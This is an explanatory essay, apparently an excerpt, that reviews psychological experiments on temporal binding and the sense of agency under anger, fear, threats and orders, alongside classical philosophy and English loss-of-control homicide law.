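People gave the shortest estimates of the gap in every experiment when they pressed the button themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that guesses in Suzuki and colleagues' study crowded towards the middle of the range and hid this difference. To check, they grouped trials by gap length in their first experiment and mixed them in the second, as Suzuki and colleagues had, but the crowding didn't differ clearly between the two. In the third they also replayed each person's own hand movements, as in the earlier study, and still found the difference. They now suspect that the earlier study's cameras tracked hands too imprecisely, though they haven't tested this. They conclude that binding depends on intention, not causality.

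Wiesing and Zimmermann's design can't quite support that conclusion, because pressing a button involves both an intention and a movement, while watching involves neither. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) separated the two by having participants move voluntarily, have the movement made for them, or simply perceive an outside event, with triggers that were about equally predictable. Both kinds of movement led to shorter estimates than the outside event, but voluntary movement did not shorten them more than passive movement did. Wiesing and Zimmermann's result may therefore be due to movement. The twitches in the 2002 experiment seem to count against this, but participants could not predict when the magnetic pulse would come. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) note in *Intentional Binding* that a later study that controlled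 for this found no difference between voluntary and involuntary movement.

Gutzeit and colleagues in Würzburg tried to change only the sense of agency. In their first experiment, 40 people pressed a key that turned a small picture yellow in some blocks of trials, and just watched a picture appear and turn yellow in others. They then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay before the picture turned yellow had lasted. On average, they underestimated the delay by 149 milliseconds when they had pressed the key and by 79 when they had only watched, which is the usual result.

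In the second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key on every trial. On some trials this turned a white picture yellow, as before. On the others, the chosen picture was already changing colour at random and changed once more after the press, so the press didn't seem to have done anything. People rated their responsibility for the colour change at 79% when the white picture turned yellow and 26% when the flickering picture changed. But they underestimated the gap by almost the same amount, 131 milliseconds in the first case and 143 in the second. The data were about seven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was a difference of the size earlier studies had found.

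The result also challenges the causal explanation, since binding occurred when people saw no causal link. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people may compress the time between any events that seem to belong together, including two events in the same trial. They acknowledge as a weakness that the press did trigger the last colour change in the flickering pictures, and that a rating of 26% is not zero. Among the quarter of participants with the lowest ratings, they again found no difference in binding, but the evidence was weak because the group was so small.

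The clock method has its own problem, because people report when something happened by saying where the clock hand was. Cao tested where people were attending by briefly showing a faint mark near the clock's rim. When people had pressed a key, they were attending to the rim before the sound came, but when a computer played the sound, they attended to it only afterwards. Since people tend to locate a fast-moving object where they are attending, this difference alone would make a self-produced sound seem earlier. Cao then replaced the keypress with a vibration on the finger 250 milliseconds before the sound, and the reported times no longer differed significantly from those for self-triggered sounds.

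Even two ways of judging the same gap can give different results. In *Method matters*, a 2026 paper, Silver, Tatler and colleagues recruited 210 people online and had them judge gaps from 200 to 2,600 milliseconds. Some typed an estimate, and others pressed the space bar twice to reproduce the gap. The judgements of people who acted differed from those of people who watched at 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 milliseconds with typed estimates, but only at 200 with reproductions. In every case, those who acted judged the gap to be longer, the opposite of the expected effect. Silver and colleagues attribute this partly to their control condition, in which the button on the screen went down instantly, whereas people who press a key may start counting when they begin to move. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that the response to their keypress came from an earlier participant, and the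 two methods disagreed again.

### What the defenders can say

Researchers can accept that causal beliefs affect binding and still treat it as a sign of agency. Hoerl and colleagues think that binding reflects the belief that one event caused another, and that people's own involvement affects the strength of that belief. Someone who chooses when to press, and hears a tone each time, has good evidence that the press is responsible. An onlooker has to consider that something else may be causing both the press and the tone. If so, a situation that makes people doubt whether their own act makes a difference could weaken binding by weakening their causal belief.

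Some evidence suggests that intentions directly affect when people feel events happen. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025), a device detected a participant's intention to close a hand from brain activity and then stimulated the muscles to close it, so the researchers could leave out either the intention or the movement. The participant reported the movement about 170 milliseconds later than usual when there was no intention, and the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier when there was no movement. Intention and movement therefore seem to feel closer together in time when both occur. But the reported time of the tone that followed didn't change in either case, so an unintended movement seemed closer to the tone than an intended one. A short perceived gap between act and tone would then be a poor sign that the act was intended.

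*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) also reports mixed results. It links binding to the sense of agency when two people act together, but finds no difference in average estimates whether people act alone, with another person or with a computer. It attributes the similar averages to how the brain connects a movement to its effect, which was equally regular in all three conditions.

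### What a change in binding shows

If people judge the gap between their keypress and a tone to be 30 milliseconds longer in one condition than in another, a researcher can conclude that their judgement of time differed, for that method and that length of gap. If the movements, the predictability of the tone and the demands on attention were the same in both conditions, the researcher can reasonably add that the press and the tone seemed less closely connected in the first condition.

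It doesn't follow that people felt less in control. They might have, but researchers have to ask them to find out, and the answers may not match the timing measurements. Grünbaum and Christensen cite studies in which implicit measures failed to correlate with each other or with what people said. Wiesing and Zimmermann, who defend binding, cite a finding that people's scores on the clock task and on interval estimates are unrelated. An unchanged gap doesn't mean that the sense of agency is intact either, as the Würzburg experiment with flickering pictures shows.

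Binding is an even weaker measure of freedom and of actual control. The perceived gap between a keypress and a tone can't show whether the person could have pressed another key, or felt that they could. Researchers have reported weaker binding in people who act in anger or under orders, and these results need the same caution. So does the cue account, because some of the best evidence for it came from binding experiments.

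### Choosing a word and predicting a picture

Pech, Berry and Cleeremans combined ratings, binding and brain recordings in *The role of intentionality, predictability and their interactions*, varying both how much choice people had and how well they could predict the result. They recruited 51 first-year students in Brussels. The files for the first fifteen didn't record the delay before the tone, and after further exclusions the ratings came from 35 people and the binding results from 29.

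On each trial the participants saw nine words in a grid, matched to the nine keys of a number pad. In free blocks they chose which key to press and when. In instructed blocks a blue outline marked the word to select, and they chose only when to press. In passive blocks they watched the computer select a word. After 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, a tone sounded and a picture appeared. In some blocks the picture always matched the selected word, in others one time in three, and in others one time in nine. Nobody told the participants about these odds.

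Participants then either estimated the gap before the tone or rated statements such as "I felt control over the selection". The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Picture always matches | Matches one time in three | Matches one time in nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free** | 68 | 58 | 57 |
| **Instructed** | 33 | 29 | 28 |
| **Passive** | 29 | 29 | 28 |

Choosing the word raised the ratings by about 31 points, much more than anything else did. A fully predictable picture added about ten points when people had chosen the word, four or five when they had followed an instruction, and nothing when they had only watched. Ratings hardly differed between one in three and one in nine, perhaps because participants didn't notice which they were getting.

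Participants gave almost the same rating when they pressed a key on instruction as when they watched a computer do the job. The difference was under two points, and the data were inconclusive about whether it was real. The clerk says something similar about her refusals. But a statement about control over the selection concerns who chose, and instructed participants could truthfully say that they hadn't chosen while feeling entirely in control of their finger movements. Answers to the ten questions were consistent enough for Pech and colleagues to average them, so the average can't distinguish having decided from having moved.

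The binding results look different. People judged the gap to be 373 milliseconds when the picture always matched, 398 when it matched one time in three and 407 when it matched one time in nine. Predictability made the gap seem shorter even for people who were only watching. Estimates for free and instructed choices were 394 and 402 milliseconds, too close to show whether choosing made a difference. The passive estimate was the shortest, at 382, which is the reverse of what one would expect from intentional binding, though Pech and colleagues think it may be noise. They add that differences in such studies are typically around 30 milliseconds, which an experiment with nine conditions may miss.

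They also recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity before a voluntary movement. It was stronger in free blocks when the picture was fully predictable. They attribute this to people preparing an act more when they can aim at a definite result. The potential didn't vary in this way before instructed presses, presumably because the outline gave people a definite target whatever picture came next.

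Pech and colleagues varied how predictable the picture was, not how well people could predict their own choice, so the experiment doesn't test the ignorance account directly. Not knowing what will happen doesn't by itself explain high ratings, because passive participants didn't know which word would turn blue and gave the lowest ratings. A defender of the account might still cite the difference between the other two groups, since free participants didn't know which word they would pick until they picked it, whereas instructed participants knew as soon as they saw the outline. A direct test would let everyone choose freely and vary how well they could foresee their choices, for instance by showing some of them an accurate forecast first. It would also have to ask whether they felt free, which is a different question from whether they felt in control.

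## Why does acting in anger feel like losing control?

The woman who shouted at her brother lost actual control if she couldn't have stopped. If she could have stopped but didn't feel that she was the one shouting, she lost only part of her sense of agency. People say "I lost control" in both situations. The ancient philosophers who wrote about anger mostly argued about whether angry people can stop, while recent experimenters have mostly tried to measure how acting in anger feels.

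### Running, and agreeing to run

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school of philosophy in Athens in the third century BC, compared emotions such as anger to running. People who are walking can stop or turn whenever they want, but people who are running can't, because their legs carry them further than they mean to go.

If anger is like running, angry people keep a good deal of control. A runner has usually chosen to start and can steer around a tree, but needs a few more steps to stop. Someone in a rage might be able to choose whom to shout at and what to say, but not to fall silent at once.

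The Roman Stoic Seneca described how people get up to speed. In the second book of *On Anger*, from the first century AD, he divides the process into three stages:

1. Something looks like an injury, and the person feels a jolt. Seneca compares it to shivering when someone splashes us with cold water. Reasoning can't prevent it, and he does not yet count it as anger.
2. The person accepts the thought that somebody has wronged them and that they ought to take revenge. They could still reject it.
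3. The person wants revenge whether they ought to take it or not, and no longer listens to reason.

So Seneca thinks that people lose control only after agreeing to something, and he blames them for agreeing.

People may accept a thought without noticing, so the woman may have agreed to one even though she realized what she was saying only as her brother heard it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion*, the philosopher Robert Solomon held that anger consists in judging that someone has insulted or offended us, and that we may make this judgement without conscious effort. Martha Nussbaum, who has a similar view, points out that anger changes or fades when we find out that a different person did the damage, or that nobody did it on purpose. This is good evidence that anger contains a judgement. It is less clear whether people can reject the judgement as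 they make it, since we can't stop believing that someone has insulted us just by deciding to.

About a century before Chrysippus, Aristotle denied that temper makes an act involuntary. If it did, he argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, animals and children would never act voluntarily. He also thinks it absurd to say that we do fine things from temper voluntarily and shameful things involuntarily, when the same person causes both. A man whose temper makes him stand up to a bully rarely says afterwards that it wasn't really him. If the woman had shouted something her brother later thanked her for, she might not say she had lost control either.

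Aristotle judged acts done in anger less harshly than planned ones, partly because he thought the person who provoked the anger had started the trouble. He compared temper to a hasty servant who runs off before hearing the end of an order.

### What angry people can still do

Seneca tells a story about Plato, who raised his hand to beat a slave, noticed that he was angry, and stood there with his arm in the air. When a friend asked what he was doing, Plato said he was punishing an angry man. The story may well be invented, but a test of actual control would have to check whether an angry person can stop an action already under way, as Plato does here.

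Psychologists use the stop-signal task to study how people stop an action. Participants respond to a signal as fast as they can, but must hold back on some trials when a second signal appears. People with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, a region of the frontal cortex, find it difficult to hold back. In *Volition and control in law and in brain science*, Christensen, Rödiger and colleagues (2024) suggest that people who lose control in anger may do so because the same circuit fails to restrain them. This is plausible, since brain scans also link the region to anger, but it extrapolates from patients with brain damage to angry people with healthy brains.

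Christensen and her co-authors know of no study that tests whether intense fear takes away people's control over their actions, and they think such a study would probably be unethical. Ethical limits also keep experimenters from making volunteers truly angry. Experimenters instead humiliate volunteers slightly, treat them unfairly or give them an impossible task, so laboratory results concern irritation more than rage.

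Research on firefighters shows that strong emotion doesn't always remove control. Trained firefighters can keep fighting a fire in extreme danger, although training doesn't eliminate their fear or its physical effects.

For ordinary anger, the best evidence comes from asking people what they did. The American psychologist Averill (1982) reported on everyday episodes of anger in *Anger and Aggression*, and *Psychological Self-Help*, an online self-help book, summarizes figures he published a year later. When something made them angry, 82% of people felt like attacking the other person verbally, and 49% did. While 40% felt like using physical force, only 10% used it, so at least three out of four people who felt like using force held back. Some 60% did something to calm down, and 19% were extra friendly.

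About a third of the physical incidents involved children, perhaps because children are around more often when people get angry. But parents who smack a child and would never hit a neighbour are choosing a target, which is a sign of control.

These were mostly mild or moderate episodes, and people may not admit to the worst ones, so the figures are weak evidence about somebody in a frenzy. They do show that wanting to lash out is different from being unable to help it, and that most people who are angry on an ordinary day feel the urge but can control it.

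### A passion or a performance?

Averill concluded that anger is something people do but interpret as something that happens to them. His 1980 definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, calls an emotion a "transitory social role" that people interpret "as a passion rather than as an action".

Averill thinks that angry people play a role in the way a judge does, by following rules that other people recognize rather than by pretending. They usually don't notice that they are doing this. He worked out the rules that Americans seem to follow. People may get angry about deliberate wrongs, and about careless ones that the culprit could put right. They should direct their anger at whoever is responsible, keep it in proportion, and get over it within a few hours or days.

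In return, the role lets people do things that others would normally condemn. In *The Social Construction of Emotion*, an interview about his career, Averill (2017) explains that this might be useful because society forbids people to hurt each other but also expects them to stand up for their rights. Someone who hits back because anger "overcame" him has defended his rights without seeming to choose violence.

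Language makes it easy to interpret anger as something that happens to a person. The Greek word for emotions, *pathē*, covered anything a thing undergoes, such as the blow of an axe on a piece of wood, and "passion" comes from a Latin verb meaning "to suffer". English speakers still say that anger grips or seizes them. But people don't respond to each other's anger as they would to a seizure. Averill observes that someone who becomes the target of anger usually asks what they did wrong, not how the anger feels.

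Averill's theory helps explain Aristotle's point about fine and shameful acts. If people call anger a passion partly to excuse themselves, they should do so more often when they regret what they did than when they are proud of it. The survey figures are weaker evidence for the theory, because they fit the rival view equally well. Angry people may hold back because the rules of anger limit how far they may go, or because anger is an animal impulse that they mostly restrain.

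Eickers and Prinz (2026) also object, in *Social Construction of Emotions 3.0*, that theories like Averill's play down the body, as if society affected only how people think about their emotions. Averill concedes that his theory is a poor fit for reflex-like reactions such as lashing out at a source of pain. The philosopher Paul Griffiths thinks that a word like "anger" covers several kinds of state, some of which humans share with other animals. If so, the woman's sudden outburst may need a different explanation from the behavior of Velleman's man, whose grievances had built up for weeks.

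The woman also felt something go wrong while she was shouting, before she had much time to interpret it. Averill might answer that people learn interpretations so thoroughly that the interpretations shape the experience itself. In his early research on grief, he tried to separate biological reactions, such as loss of appetite, from mourning customs. He gave up because customs can feel just as compelling to the bereaved as instincts. This shows that a learned response can feel involuntary, but not that the feeling of losing control in anger is learned.

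### Pressing a key while angry

In *I just lost it! Fear and anger reduce the sense of agency*, Christensen, Di Costa and colleagues (2019) tested whether strong emotion weakens the sense of agency at the time of acting. They ran three experiments with 20 women in each and used the clock method to measure temporal binding. They measured only action binding, the shift in the reported time of the keypress towards the tone.

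In the two fear experiments, the researchers gave each woman electric shocks at a level she found painful but bearable. When the word "threat" was on the screen, she might get a shock at any moment. Only five of the 37 trials in each threat block included one, and the researchers left those trials out of the analysis. When the word was "safe", there were no painful shocks.

In the anger experiment, the screen sometimes changed colour, and the women then had to reach across and press another key as fast as they could. They had a bonus of £2.50 and lost 25p each time they were too slow. The computer was set to report that they were too slow every time, so they lost the whole bonus after ten attempts. In the neutral blocks they practised the same task with no feedback and no money at stake.

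The women rated their fear or anger afterwards on a scale from −3 (not at all) to +3 (very much). The p-value in the table is the probability that, if the emotion had no effect, the difference would be at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Experiment | Emotion | First block with a tone | Average rating | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
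| **1** | Fear | Threat for half the women, safe for the others | 1.15 in threat blocks | 0.049 |
| **2** | Fear | Always threat | 0.8 in threat blocks, −2.85 in safe ones | 0.065 |
| **3** | Anger | Always anger | 0.8 in anger blocks, 0.1 in neutral ones | 0.040 |

In all three experiments, binding was weaker in the emotional blocks. In a supplement, Christensen and colleagues call the anger result "contrary to our predictions". Anger drives people to act, so it might have been expected to strengthen the sense of agency.

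The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers tested 20 women per experiment to have a 95% chance of detecting a large effect. With an effect that large, the p-values would usually have been below 0.01, but all three are close to 0.05, and one is above it. The 2024 article by Christensen, Rödiger and colleagues nevertheless describes all three results as significant.

The order of the blocks is a more specific problem. Suppose that fear lowers binding by an amount *F*, and that binding rises by an amount *L* from one block to the next as people get used to the task. The blocks alternated, so the difference between safe and threat blocks would be

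- *F* + *L* for women who began with a threat block, because their safe blocks came later, and
- *F* − *L* for women who began with a safe block.

In experiment 1, the ten women who began with a threat block showed a clear difference (p = 0.012), and the ten who began with a safe block showed almost none (p = 0.82), as we would expect if *F* and *L* were about equal. Averaging the two groups cancels *L*, so experiment 1 is still some evidence for an effect of fear. But Christensen and colleagues responded by always starting with the emotional block in experiments 2 and 3, which therefore measured *F* + *L*. In their defence, if binding rose steadily, it should have differed between the first and second rounds of blocks, and it did not differ significantly.

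The anger was also mild, averaging 0.8, which is barely above the middle of the scale. Ratings in the neutral blocks were only 0.7 lower, perhaps because the women were still annoyed. The researchers had replaced two participants who said they didn't care about the bonus and six who reported fear as well as anger, though the two emotions often occur together in life.

The women also weren't acting out of anger, since they pressed the key because the experimenter had asked them to, and it made a harmless sound. Someone who shouts at her brother does so because she is angry at him. The experiment may be better evidence of how anger affects unrelated acts, such as locking the front door after a quarrel, than of how it affects what people do in the quarrel.

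The women seem to have kept their actual control. They pressed when they chose, and their time judgements were no more erratic in the emotional blocks. When the colour changed, they reached the other key in about 0.6 seconds in the anger blocks and 2.3 seconds in the neutral ones, though the money probably explains much of the difference. If binding measures the sense of agency, they kept control but felt it less. But the researchers report no ratings of how much control the women felt, and the Würzburg experiment with flickering pictures suggests that binding may not track the feeling at all.

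### Anger or excitement?

Warren (2019), in *People's sense of control over their actions is reduced*, a report for the British Psychological Society, points out that the researchers did not test any pleasant emotions. Anger and fear both get people worked up, and any other form of excitement might also reduce their sense of control.

Render and Jansen (2020), in *Influence of arousal on intentional binding*, measured binding in 90 people before and after they watched either a sex scene or a documentary about the solar system. The sex scene had no detectable effect on binding. But across both groups, participants whose arousal ratings rose most tended to show weaker action binding afterwards. The correlation was 0.29, so changes in arousal accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how binding changed.

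A later study of 59 people, *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*, did find a difference between groups. Action binding fell from 35 to 17 milliseconds after a sex scene, stayed about the same after romantic scenes from *Pride and Prejudice*, and rose from 15 to 36 milliseconds after film of a street. Part of the difference between groups therefore comes from the rise in the comparison group, which watched the street. That rise also suggests that binding may increase with practice, which would matter for the anger experiment.

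An earlier study by Wen and colleagues found instead that arousal strengthens binding, but its participants estimated intervals rather than reading a clock. Their ratings of their own agency didn't change. Arousal may explain the anger result, but researchers don't yet agree on whether it strengthens or weakens binding.

Angry acts also tend to turn out badly, which could itself affect the sense of agency. The Bial Foundation's *Did you know that the control you feel influences your action?* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Marika Mariano and Laura Zapparoli of 21 studies with over a thousand participants. Binding was stronger when an action had a good result than when it had a bad one, but this sometimes reversed when the bad result was morally serious or physically painful. In *The enhancement of temporal binding effect after negative social feedback* (2024), binding was also stronger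 after disapproval than after approval. Hurting one's brother is morally serious and earns disapproval, so if these findings carry over, the woman should feel more like the author of what she said once she sees his face.

### Loss of control in English law

English law recognizes anger and fear as possible grounds for convicting someone who kills of manslaughter instead of murder. This matters a great deal to the defendant because murder carries a mandatory life sentence. Under section 54 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which Christensen, Rödiger and their co-authors reprint, the defence has three parts:

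1. The defendant killed because of a loss of self-control.
2. The loss of self-control had a "qualifying trigger".
3. A person of the defendant's sex and age, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted in a similar way in the same circumstances.

Section 55 defines two triggers, which can combine. One is fear of serious violence from the victim. The other is something done or said that was extremely grave and gave the defendant a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged. Defendants can't rely on a situation they stirred up to have an excuse for violence, and sexual infidelity doesn't count as a trigger. In *R v Clinton* (2012), however, the Court of Appeal allowed juries to consider infidelity as part of the context when there is another trigger.

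Section 56 abolished the defence of provocation. Judges had required a "sudden and temporary" loss of self-control, which suited men who lashed out better than women who killed a violent partner some time after an attack. Under the 2009 Act the loss of control need not be sudden, though the defence fails if the defendant acted from "a considered desire for revenge". Once there is enough evidence for a jury to consider the defence, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

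The rules are still in force but may change. In December 2024 the government announced that the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, would review the law of homicide, including the partial defences to murder.

The Act doesn't define loss of self-control. In *R v Jewell* (2014) the Court of Appeal described it as losing the ability to act in accordance with considered judgement, or losing normal powers of reasoning. The test concerns abilities, so a defendant who merely felt out of control wouldn't meet it. Chrysippus's runner might, depending on how long he takes to stop. In *R v Goodwin* (2018) the defendant said he had feared serious violence when his friend attacked him with a hammer. His own attack lasted an estimated five minutes or more, and the court held that a jury could decide he was no longer afraid for much of it.

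But the defence requires a trigger as well as a loss of control. A man who goes berserk and kills somebody for taking his parking space may have less control than a woman who kills after years of abuse, yet he is guilty of murder. The defence also depends on whether the anger was justified and whether an ordinary person might have given way to it. This is close to Averill's theory that anger has rules, and he remarks that such trials in a sense put the victim on trial too.

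Christensen, Rödiger and their co-authors want the law to distinguish more sharply between fear and anger. They argue that the law could expect people to restrain their anger but make more allowance for fear, because fear depends mainly on older structures deep in the brain, whereas anger involves the cortex, which also supports reasoning and self-control. The inference is loose, because the brain regions involved in an emotion don't show how well people can control it, and firefighters do their jobs while frightened. The 2019 experiments don't support treating the two emotions differently either, since binding fell in both fear and anger.

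### Feeling less responsible

Even if better experiments confirmed that anger weakens the sense of agency, it wouldn't follow that angry people are less responsible for what they do. Christensen and colleagues make this point too. They add that the women in their experiments had a weaker sense of agency but did not lose it, and presumably knew what they were doing throughout.

Responsibility seems to depend much more on whether the person could have acted differently, and on what they knew, than on whether the action felt like their own. If the feeling determined responsibility, the clerk who barely feels that her refusals are hers would be less responsible for them than a conscientious colleague who agonizes over every one. Participants who felt that they were moving another person's hands would also be responsible for what those hands did.

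Courts also have a practical reason not to rely on how defendants say they felt. Someone who says "I did not do it" may be telling the truth, lying, or sincerely reporting that they had little sense of having acted. Every defendant has a motive to report that feeling, whether or not they had it.

Even people who really can't stop may be responsible for getting to that point. A runner who can't stop at the kerb could have slowed down earlier. Christensen and colleagues mention that anger management courses teach people to walk away before they "lose it", and the law might reasonably expect the same. The woman had already quarrelled with her brother about the house and decided to stay calm, so she presumably knew there was a risk. She could have gone out to the garden when she felt the jolt.

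The feeling could still matter indirectly. People who feel that their anger has taken over may stop trying to restrain it, so a weaker sense of agency could reduce their actual control. An experiment could test this by lowering people's sense of agency and then measuring how well they stop themselves from acting. If they did worse, the feeling would be relevant to responsibility, but only because it had affected what they were able to do.

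## What happens to the sense of agency under threats and orders?

Someone who gives in to a threat usually keeps more control than someone in a rage. The robber at the cash machine relies on this, because his threat would be useless if the victim couldn't control his fingers.

The worse a robber's threat, the easier it is for the victim, the robber and any bystander to foresee that the victim will pay. But this certainty can't be the reason the victim feels forced, since a customer who orders chocolate ice cream every week is just as sure of what they will do and doesn't feel forced. Philosophers who write about threats have mostly focused on what the threatened person wants and who made the alternatives worse.

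### The captain in the storm

In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an act forced when its origin lies outside the person, who contributes nothing to it. His examples are people carried off by the wind or by other people. Aristotle's harder case is a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody throws goods away for the sake of it, but any sensible person would do so to save the ship and everyone on board.

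Aristotle discusses a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm to save the ship. He calls such acts "mixed" and thinks they are closer to voluntary than to forced, because the captain chooses the act when he does it and the movement of his limbs starts in him. Aristotle says much the same about a man who does something shameful because a tyrant is holding his parents and children.

The word "mixed" also fits the man at the cash machine. He chooses to hand over the money because he wants to get out alive, but he doesn't want to give it up. If asked whether he did what he wanted, he could fairly answer "yes" or "no."

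Aristotle didn't think that a threat excuses everything. He says a person should die rather than commit certain acts, and he finds it absurd that a character in Euripides claims to have been compelled to kill his mother. Similarly, English law doesn't allow duress as a defence to murder, even when the killer was threatened with death.

Thomas Hobbes took up the same captain in *Leviathan* (1651) and dropped the qualification. "Fear and liberty are consistent," he wrote, because the captain throws his goods into the sea willingly and could refuse to. By liberty, Hobbes meant that no outside obstacle, such as a locked door, stops a person from doing what he has a will to do, so fear doesn't take it away. He held that a man who promises a thief money in return for his life has to pay, unless the civil law releases him.

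Hobbes is right that the captain keeps control. His definition is less helpful about how the captain feels, because it makes a man who pays a robber as free as a man who buys a hat. People often dislike all their options without feeling forced. For example, a patient who has to choose between two unpleasant treatments may feel that the decision is entirely hers. So Hobbes could not explain the difference in feeling by replying that the man who pays the robber merely dislikes his options.

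### What makes a proposal a threat?

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to say exactly what coercion is in an article called *Coercion* (1969). In simplified form, his account of the robbery would be:

1. The robber tells the man that something bad will happen to him if he keeps his money.
2. This makes keeping the money much less attractive than it was.
3. The robber says it in order to get the man to hand the money over.
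4. The man hands it over, at least partly to avoid the harm.

The account depends on distinguishing threats from offers, because a shopkeeper also gets people to hand over money by telling them what will happen if they do and if they don't. Nozick distinguishes them by comparing the proposal with the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes the consequences of an act worse than they would have been, and an offer makes them better.

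"Expected" can mean what is likely to happen or what morally ought to happen, and the two may differ. Nozick imagines a master who beats his slave every morning, and who one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain job. The proposal is better than what the slave would predict, but much worse than how the master ought to treat him. Nozick thinks that in such cases we should compare the proposal with whichever of the two the person would prefer. The slave would prefer to be treated as he ought to be, so the master is making a threat.

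Nozick also points out that rational people are usually willing to receive offers but would normally rather not receive threats. A woman who hears about a discount is no worse off, even if she buys nothing. The man at the cash machine would much rather the robber had never spoken to him. He uses this difference to explain why a choice made under threat isn't fully the person's own, although the person does choose.

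This helps distinguish the robbery from a shop raising its prices. Customers who walk out keep the money they came in with, but the man can't refuse the robber and go back to how things were. Other cases are less clear. If a chemist who has always supplied a vital medicine suddenly demands ten times the price, patients may well feel that he is threatening them.

### Does it matter who is behind the danger?

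In *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1973), Frankfurt argued instead that a threat coerces someone, in the sense that removes responsibility, only if the person can't resist the wish to escape the harm. One man may hand over his savings because he judges that they aren't worth the risk, though he could have refused. Another may be so frightened that he would have paid even if he had thought it wrong or foolish. The second man's fear moves him whether he wants it to or not, like an unwilling addict's craving, and in that respect the motive isn't his own.

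Both men keep actual control, but the frightened man can't bring himself to intend anything else. So Frankfurt's distinction depends on whether people can choose their motives, not on whether they feel forced. The calm man isn't coerced on this view, yet he is likely to say afterwards that he had no choice.

Frankfurt ends by comparing two walkers who reach a fork in the road. A man on the hillside threatens to start an avalanche if the first walker goes left. The second walker sees nobody, but notices that the snow will come down on anyone who goes left. Both turn right for the same reason. Frankfurt thinks they choose equally freely, and that although we say only the first was coerced, this is just a useful way of talking.

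If he is right, the captain and the robbed man should feel equally unfree, even though the robbed man has somebody to resent. Resenting someone for using you is different from feeling that you didn't act, and you can have either feeling without the other. Someone might resent the man on the hillside and still feel that turning right was entirely their own decision.

### Giving orders in a laboratory

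Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) point out in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* that coercion in the strict sense means force or the threat of force, and that studying it experimentally would violate ethical codes. They and other psychologists use the word "coercion" for a milder situation in which an experimenter tells participants to do something unpleasant to another person.

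The women in the fear experiments described earlier faced the threat of electric shocks, but the shocks could come whatever they did, so nobody was using the threat to make them do anything. In the experiments on orders, participants are told what to do without being threatened.

Stanley Milgram's obedience studies in the 1960s measured how far people would go but not how they felt at the time, and the victims were actors. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) used real victims in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*. They recruited 60 female students in London, in pairs of strangers.

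1. The two women sat face to face. One was the agent and the other the "victim", and they later swapped roles.
2. The agent could press one of two keys. In one group, the first key took 5p from the victim and gave it to the agent. In another group, it gave the victim a painful electric shock and the agent 5p. The second key did neither.
3. Whichever key she pressed, a tone sounded after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds.
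4. She wrote down how long the gap between the press and the tone had seemed to last.

In the free-choice condition, the agent decided which key to press while the experimenter looked elsewhere. In the ordered condition, the experimenter stood next to the agent and told her what to do on each trial. Participants also pressed the space bar whenever they liked in one control task, and let the experimenter push their finger down on it in another.

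When free to choose, agents harmed the other woman on slightly more than half the trials. On average, they estimated the gap at 437 milliseconds when they followed orders and 370 when they chose. If temporal binding reflects agency, they felt less agency under orders. The difference was about the same whether or not they did harm on a given trial, so it probably didn't come from guilt or from the excitement of hurting someone.

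Caspar and colleagues repeated the shock version in Brussels with 20 women while recording their brain activity. The estimates were 424.5 milliseconds under orders and 366 with free choice. The researchers also measured the N1, a brief negative change in the brain's electrical activity after a sound. The N1 was about a quarter weaker when the agents had followed orders, although the tones were identical. They concluded that people process the results of their acts less fully when someone else has told them to act.

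The N1 is hard to interpret as a sign of agency because many earlier studies found that it is weaker for sounds people make themselves than for other sounds. By that standard, a weaker N1 would mean more agency. Caspar and colleagues reply that their tones came too long after the keypress for this effect to occur.

They also asked participants afterwards how responsible they had felt, from 0 to 100%.

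| | Average responsibility |
|---|---|
| **Chose whether to give a shock** | 87% |
| **Chose a key that did no harm** | 56% |
| **Followed orders about the shocks** | 35% |
| **Experimenter pushed their finger down** | 18% |

Caspar and colleagues suggest that people who obey may experience their acts as closer to passive movements than to fully voluntary ones. The time estimates fit this, because they didn't differ significantly between ordered and passive presses, though with such small groups the study could easily have missed a real difference. The responsibility ratings fit it less well, because participants felt twice as responsible when they had obeyed as when the experimenter had moved their finger.

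Someone who follows an order to give a shock still has some control, because they have to understand the order, find the right key and press it, and could press the other one. Caspar and colleagues don't offer their results as an excuse for people who say they were only obeying orders, but they suggest that the law might pay more attention to those who give the orders.

### Does the commander feel it instead?

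If people who obey orders feel less agency, perhaps those who give the orders feel more. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested this in *Only giving orders?* with groups of three women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander freely chose what to order, and both she and the agent earned money for each shock.

Agents again judged the gap to be longer when they obeyed (487 milliseconds) than when they chose for themselves (437). Commanders, who pressed nothing themselves, judged the gap between the agent's keypress and the tone to be 477 milliseconds when they had given the order and 475 when they had only watched. So giving orders did not detectably increase their sense of agency by this measure.

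In a second experiment, the commander pressed a key to display an instruction on the agent's screen. The agent could follow or ignore the instruction in the free-choice condition but had to follow it in the two ordered conditions. The commander chose the instruction in one ordered condition, and a random process chose it in the other. Commanders now estimated the time between their own keypress and the tone, and those estimates also didn't differ significantly between conditions.

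The responsibility ratings tell a different story from the time estimates. Each participant rated herself in both roles.

| | As agent | As commander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent could ignore the instruction** | 83% | 42% | 125% |
| **Agent had to follow the commander's choice** | 37% | 90% | 127% |
| **Agent had to follow a random instruction** | 36% | 64% | 100% |

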